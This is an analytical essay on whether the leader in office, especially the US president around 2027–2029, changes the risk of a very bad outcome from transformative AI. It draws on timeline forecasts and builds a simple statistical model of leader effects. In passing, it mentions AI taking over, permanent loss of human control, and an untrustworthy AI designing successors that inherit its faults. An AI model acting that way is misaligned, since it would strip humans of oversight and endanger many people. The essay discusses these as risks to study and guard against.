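Trump's presidency ends on 20 January 2029, and several groups now expect the most important advances in AI around then or earlier. Estimating how much the leader's identity could matter requires combining these forecasts with the political calendar and the leader effects that researchers have measured in other fields.

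### When could it arrive?

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group later thought this was too fast, then changed its mind again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

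Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4%.

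They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. The last column shows the time from each estimated date to the next presidential inauguration.

| Method | Estimated arrival | Months before January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | 23 |
| Steady improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 | 18 or 16 |
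| Growing speed-up for each gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 | 18 or 13 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 | About 14 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 7 |

Every date in the table falls within Trump's term. But the methods behind those dates are not independent, since they draw heavily on METR's estimate and on information from one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

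The group's forecasts have moved a great deal in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, newer data suggested 75%. Counting from April 2025, this modest revision would move the end of the leap to about December 2028, from after the inauguration to before it.

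In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The November revision came less than three months after the August update.

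Other forecasters have shifted in the same direction. Sentinel, a team that searches millions of news items a week for signs of coming catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

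People who expected fast AI progress have recently made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. The heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

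The trend could still slow. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* mentions a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI becomes harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

### Capabilities and their effects

People also disagree about what happens after the capabilities exist. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but patients will not get them sooner unless clinical trials also speed up. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with two other transformative technologies, electricity and the internet.

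Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers shows AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and they give no date for transformative AI.

The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly discuss what it will change. The definition of transformative AI given at the start depends on what AI changes, so a superhuman researcher that existed only in a laboratory in December 2027 would not yet count.

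The most relevant date for leaders' influence may instead be the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. Mowshowitz lists it among several milestones that people confuse. Leaders matter if they are in office during the decisions that settle the outcome. Those decisions could come before most people notice any change in their lives, if everything depends on how a company trains one system. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, they could stretch over decades and involve five or six presidents.

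### The political calendar

| Date | Event | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | New US Congress | The constraints on Trump |
| Spring 2027 | French presidential election | The president, since Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress | The party's leadership, though Xi Jinping may stay |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Nothing until January |
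| 20 January 2029 | US inauguration | The president, since nobody can be elected more than twice |
| By August 2029 | British general election | The governing party |

Some of these dates are uncertain. A British governing party can replace its prime minister at any time, as the Conservatives did twice in 2022. Leaders can also die, resign or be overthrown before their terms end.

If the first superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, Trump and Xi will probably be in office. Macron will still be president of France if it appears in February, the earliest estimated date, but his successor will be in office if it appears in July or later. If Sentinel's date is right, it will appear during an American election campaign or the handover that follows. Anthropic seems to take the possibility of an early date seriously. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing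 that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### Putting a number on the choice of leader

Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI leads to a very bad outcome, such as a catastrophe that kills many millions of people or a permanent loss of human control. The 10% is an illustration, not a forecast. The estimate also needs five assumptions:

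1. The risk is 10% on average across all the people who might be in office.
2. One can score outcomes from worst to best, and the scores follow a bell curve. The lowest 10% are the very bad ones.
3. Each score is the sum of the leader's contribution and everything else, including structure and luck, and the two are unrelated.
4. The quality of leaders also follows a bell curve, and differences between leaders account for a share *s* of the variance in scores.
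5. One leader is in office throughout the period that settles the outcome.

With everything measured in standard deviations, the score is:

score = √s × leader's quality + √(1−s) × everything else

On a bell curve, the lowest 10% of scores are those below −1.28. For a leader whose quality is *q* standard deviations above average, the risk is therefore:

risk = Φ[(−1.28 − q√s) ÷ √(1−s)]

Φ (phi) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If *s* is 5%, √s is 0.224 and √(1−s) is 0.975. For a leader one standard deviation better than average, the number in brackets is (−1.28 − 0.224) ÷ 0.975, or −1.54, which gives a risk of 6%. For a leader one standard deviation worse than average, it is (−1.28 + 0.224) ÷ 0.975, or −1.08, which gives a risk of 14%.

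| Leaders' share of the variance (s) | Risk under a leader one standard deviation better | Risk under a leader one standard deviation worse | Average gap between two leaders picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 12% | 2 points |
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 4 points |
| 9% | 5% | 15% | 6 points |
| 24% | 2% | 18% | 10 points |

The last two rows come from research on economic growth. Berry and Fowler published the figure of 24%, but their result is probably closer to 9% as a share of the variance. Nobody has estimated *s* for AI.

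Even in the first row, where 99% of the variance has nothing to do with leaders, the worse leader raises the risk by about half. One reason is that variance is a squared quantity, so if the leader's contribution has a standard deviation one-tenth as large as the total, it makes up only one-hundredth of the variance. The other reason is that very bad outcomes lie in the tail of the curve. When *s* is 5%, going from the better leader to the worse one shifts the curve by less than half a standard deviation. That hardly changes the typical outcome, but it more than doubles the area under the curve below the cut-off.

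The outcome would reveal little about the leader, since with *s* at 5% the worse one would still avoid disaster 86% of the time.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Comparing a leader one standard deviation above average with one a standard deviation below favors the view that leaders matter, because two leaders picked at random differ by at least that much only about one time in six. The last column of the table is a better guide to an ordinary change of leader. Even those figures may be too high for rivals who came through the same parties and careers. If the correlation between their qualities were 0.5, the gaps would be about 30% smaller.

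The starting risk matters too. If it were 1% instead of 10% and *s* were still 5%, the two leaders in the example would face risks of 0.4% and 1.6%. If it were 30%, they would face 22% and 38%. A lower starting risk therefore makes the difference in percentage points smaller but the ratio between the two risks larger.

The fifth assumption is the least realistic. If the American president and China's leader had equal and independent influence, and together accounted for 5% of the variance, each would account for 2.5%. The risk would then be 7% under a better American president and 13% under a worse one. If the outcome instead depended on the average quality of three successive presidents, as it might if AI's effects came slowly, replacing a better president with a worse one in one of the three positions would raise the risk only from 9% to 11%.

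Leaders' effects also seem to be skewed toward harm, which a bell curve doesn't capture. Among Europe's monarchs, the damage came mainly from the most inbred 30%, and Rizio and Skali found that harmful autocrats were more common than helpful ones. If leaders' effects on AI outcomes are similarly skewed, avoiding a terrible leader matters more than finding an excellent one.

### Delaying AI past an election

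People sometimes argue for speeding up or slowing down AI because of who would be in charge when it arrived. Suppose governments or companies delay transformative AI by one year, and it had been equally likely to arrive at any time in a four-year presidential term. The delay would move its arrival past the next inauguration only if it had been due in the last year of the term, a one in four chance. With *s* at 5%, the average gap is about 4 points, so the delay would change the risk by about 1 point on average, in either direction.

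The effect would be even smaller at most inaugurations, because the sitting president may be starting a second term. Of the 20 scheduled inaugurations from 1949 to 2025, 12 brought in a different president. A new president is certain in January 2029, though the winner could be Vice-President JD Vance or someone else close to Trump.

For a particular forecast, the chance that a delay changes who is president can be very different from one in four. If the decisive moment were due in February 2027, a 20-month delay would still leave Trump in office, whereas an eight-month delay from mid-2028 would move it into his successor's term.

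All this concerns only the size of the change, which could be for better or worse. If nobody knows whether the next president will handle AI better than the present one, the possible improvements and declines cancel out, and the expected gain from the delay is zero. Economic growth followed the same pattern after leaders died in office, with increases and decreases that cancelled out.

A delay helps on average only if there is some reason to think that the successor will be better. Someone who was 70% sure of this would expect the new president to lower the risk 70% of the time and raise it 30% of the time. Assuming the gap is the same size in both cases, the expected gain is:

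(0.7 − 0.3) × 4.4 points × ¼ = 0.44 points

Seventy per cent confidence is high, given how poorly education, age and experience predict a leader's results. A supporter of the current president could be 70% sure of the opposite and use the same formula to conclude that AI should arrive sooner.

There are better reasons to delay than a change of president. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the method for training one. If an extra year of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, that one-point reduction would be more than twice the 0.44 points in the example, and it would not depend on who was in office.

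A delay could also happen to end just after an inauguration, when many senior posts are empty. A government might therefore be less able to deal with a dangerous new system in March 2029 than in March 2028, even under a better president.

Leadership can also affect timing. Whether a long pause happens at all may depend on the president, who can pressure companies without new laws and negotiate with China. A president who arranged a pause would affect both when transformative AI arrives and who is in office at the time.

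### Do the results for growth and war carry over?

The evidence on growth is a weak basis for choosing *s*. Most of it covers national leaders of every kind, and the strongest study found no effect in established democracies. Easterly and Pennings estimate the leaders' share in those democracies at 14%, but that figure may reflect persistent booms rather than good leadership.

The share of variance due to leaders also depends on the length of the period measured. If leaders account for 9% of the variance in growth from one year to the next, and luck in each year is unrelated to luck in the others, they account for about 28% of the variance in average growth over four years, because luck partly evens out and the leader's contribution does not. Transformative AI will presumably happen only once, so it is hard to say which figure is the right comparison. If the outcome depends on hundreds of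 separate decisions, luck can even out across them and the higher figure is more relevant. But if it depends mostly on a fact about the technology, such as how hard it is to make a superhuman system obey its developers, even the lower figure could be much too high.

Research on war provides no estimate of the share. Its findings are consistent with the choice between realistic candidates halving or doubling the risk, but also with much smaller effects. In the model above, if *s* is just under 4%, the risk under a leader one standard deviation worse than average is twice the risk under a leader one standard deviation better than average.

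There are good reasons to expect AI to be different from both, and they point in opposite directions.

#### Choices that are hard to reverse

Leaders would matter more for AI than for economic growth if early decisions about AI were hard to undo. A later government can change a bad budget, but it cannot call back the copies of a dangerous model that an earlier government let a company publish for anyone to download. Nor can it call back a stolen model, or advanced chips that have reached another country. Lifland and colleagues worry most about a company using an untrustworthy AI to design that AI's successors, since each new system could inherit the fault and be harder for humans to check.

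The harm a president's decision does can depend heavily on whether a successor can reverse it. Suppose a policy adds half a percentage point to the risk of disaster each year it remains in force. If the next president cancels it after two years, the total added risk is about 1 point. If nobody can cancel it for 20 years, the total is almost 10 points.

Early decisions about nuclear weapons varied in how long they lasted. Truman's rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack has suited every later president and still stands, but his refusal to let the military hold the weapons lasted only a few years. The first decisions about AI may also last only if they suit the people who inherit them, unless the technology itself makes them permanent.

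The research organisation RAND has advised the US government to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will go. RAND calls this strategy "Freedom of Action" (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). The money would go to safety research, ways to verify international agreements, better knowledge of other countries' AI, and emergency plans. A president who followed this advice would leave more choices to later presidents, so it would matter less who holds the office at any one time.

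#### Power in fewer hands

Leaders have had the most influence where nobody could stop them, and AI could weaken some of the constraints on them. In Tolstoy's account, Napoleon needed corporals who were willing to serve. A leader with AI systems that did the work of officials, analysts and soldiers would depend less on such people.

This has already begun with surveillance. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the American government can buy records of people's locations, payments and browsing without a warrant. He argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that people were protected only because there was too much data to analyse, and that AI has made the analysis cheap. If courts and legislatures do not respond, *s* could rise during the transition. Results from today's democracies would then be a poor guide, and results from personalist regimes, where leaders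 seem to do the most damage, would be more relevant.

#### Companies, rivals and shared incentives

A president might matter less, however, because companies rather than governments decide how to train the models. As McGuire notes, the leading American developers have held back their most advanced models without any legal duty to do so. If the outcome depends on a training decision that no official hears about in time, the company's chief executive may matter more than the president.

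Rival countries also limit what leaders can do. An American president who wants to slow AI development has to worry that China won't, and China's leader has the same worry about the United States. This pressure might lead very different leaders to the same choice. But the Cuban missile crisis put similar pressure on everyone in Kennedy's meetings, and he and his advisers still disagreed about how much risk to take.

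Leaders in the same situation may also come to want the same things, as Starmer and Trump seemed to when their governments renamed their AI testing bodies. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, written in summer 2026, Noema editor Nathan Gardels saw a similar convergence on who should profit from AI. He reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund that would give the public half the stock of the big AI companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said half was too much but has proposed his own fund, which would start with a 2.5% tax on very large companies, payable in shares. Trump called public ownership "very interesting", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz also supports a public fund, though not direct government ownership.

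But a 50% stake is very different from a 2.5% tax. Sanders also wants the government to have seats on the companies' boards and the power to block their decisions, which neither Altman nor Cruz has proposed. Even when leaders agree on a slogan, which of them is in office could still make a large difference to the details of the policy.

A share of between 1% and 9% seems a reasonable judgement for an American president, which would make the average gap between two possible presidents about 2 to 6 percentage points when the risk is 10%. The range is not lower mainly because presidents can do so much about AI without Congress, and not higher mainly because leaders of democracies have shown so little effect on economic growth. It is hard to rule out a share near zero, or one well above 9% if a president could make irreversible decisions alone.

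### Is the 2028 election crucial?

Some people who worry about AI argue that the most useful thing ordinary Americans can do is help choose a president who shares their concern. They especially emphasize the early 2028 primaries, when each party picks its candidate. By November, voters will have only two realistic options, and both may have thought little about AI.

Gardels and McGuire both expect AI to dominate the campaign. McGuire writes that it will be the most important issue of the election, although it played no part in 2024 and was not among voters' main concerns in a recent Gallup poll. He relies on two studies that found the capabilities of the best models doubling about every four months. Eight more doublings by the election would make them roughly 250 times more capable, but a model 250 times better on a benchmark may not be 250 times more useful or more frightening. He has more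 direct evidence in voters' feelings about AI, which are positive for only 26% and negative for 46%, though most of them have not yet lost a job to it.

The 2028 primaries could be unusually important. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* predicts open contests in both parties, with candidates opposed to AI in each, and a general election that a few hundred thousand votes could decide. Neither party has a settled position on AI. Vance has praised voluntary agreements with companies, while Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters have demanded mandatory testing. Among Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has joined Sanders in calling for a halt to new data centres. Gavin Newsom, whom many regard as the early favourite, signed California's law on frontier models and wants citizens to own shares in the AI economy. Two candidates from the same party could therefore differ more on AI than the average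 Republican and the average Democrat do.

Sceptics reply that AI has rarely decided how Americans vote. Voters have put prices, jobs and immigration first, and politicians often hear from groups that consider their cause the most important in the world. AI could become urgent quickly if many people lost their jobs or a large attack shut down hospitals, much as COVID-19 did within a few weeks in early 2020, but a shock in summer 2028 would come too late to affect the primaries.

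Candidates' present views are also a weak guide to what they would do in office. Trump took office promising to leave AI developers alone, and within eighteen months his administration had forced a company to withdraw a model. Candidates have more than a year to change their minds before the first votes, which is an argument for trying to persuade all the likely ones instead of backing a favourite. Concern about AI is now spread across both parties, but making it a campaign issue could change that, because once one party adopts a cause, the other often turns against it.

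Timing is the most serious objection. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and the decisive choices follow within months, Trump will make them, or fail to, before the general election. Events next year in Washington, Beijing and the companies would then matter far more than the primaries. McGuire similarly warns that the longer Congress puts off careful legislation, the more likely it is to pass a hasty, badly designed law after a crisis.

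The model can give a rough idea of what better-informed voters could achieve. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the decisive period falls in the presidential term that begins in 2029. Suppose also that campaigning about AI raises the chance that voters pick the better of two candidates from 50% to 60%. With *s* at 5%, the expected reduction in risk is:

0.4 × 0.1 × 4.4 points = 0.18 points

That would lower the risk of a very bad outcome from 10% to about 9.8%. If the disaster could kill many millions of people, even this small reduction would save many lives on average, and a campaign to achieve it would be well worth the money. But all three numbers are guesses, and an equally determined campaign for the wrong candidate would raise the risk by the same amount.

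The estimate is most sensitive to the 40% figure, which could be close to zero on the fastest forecasts. On the slowest forecasts, the next president would almost certainly govern for part of the transition, but would be only one of several presidents to do so. The 2028 election would therefore matter most if the decisive choices came in the early 2030s and within a few years of each other.
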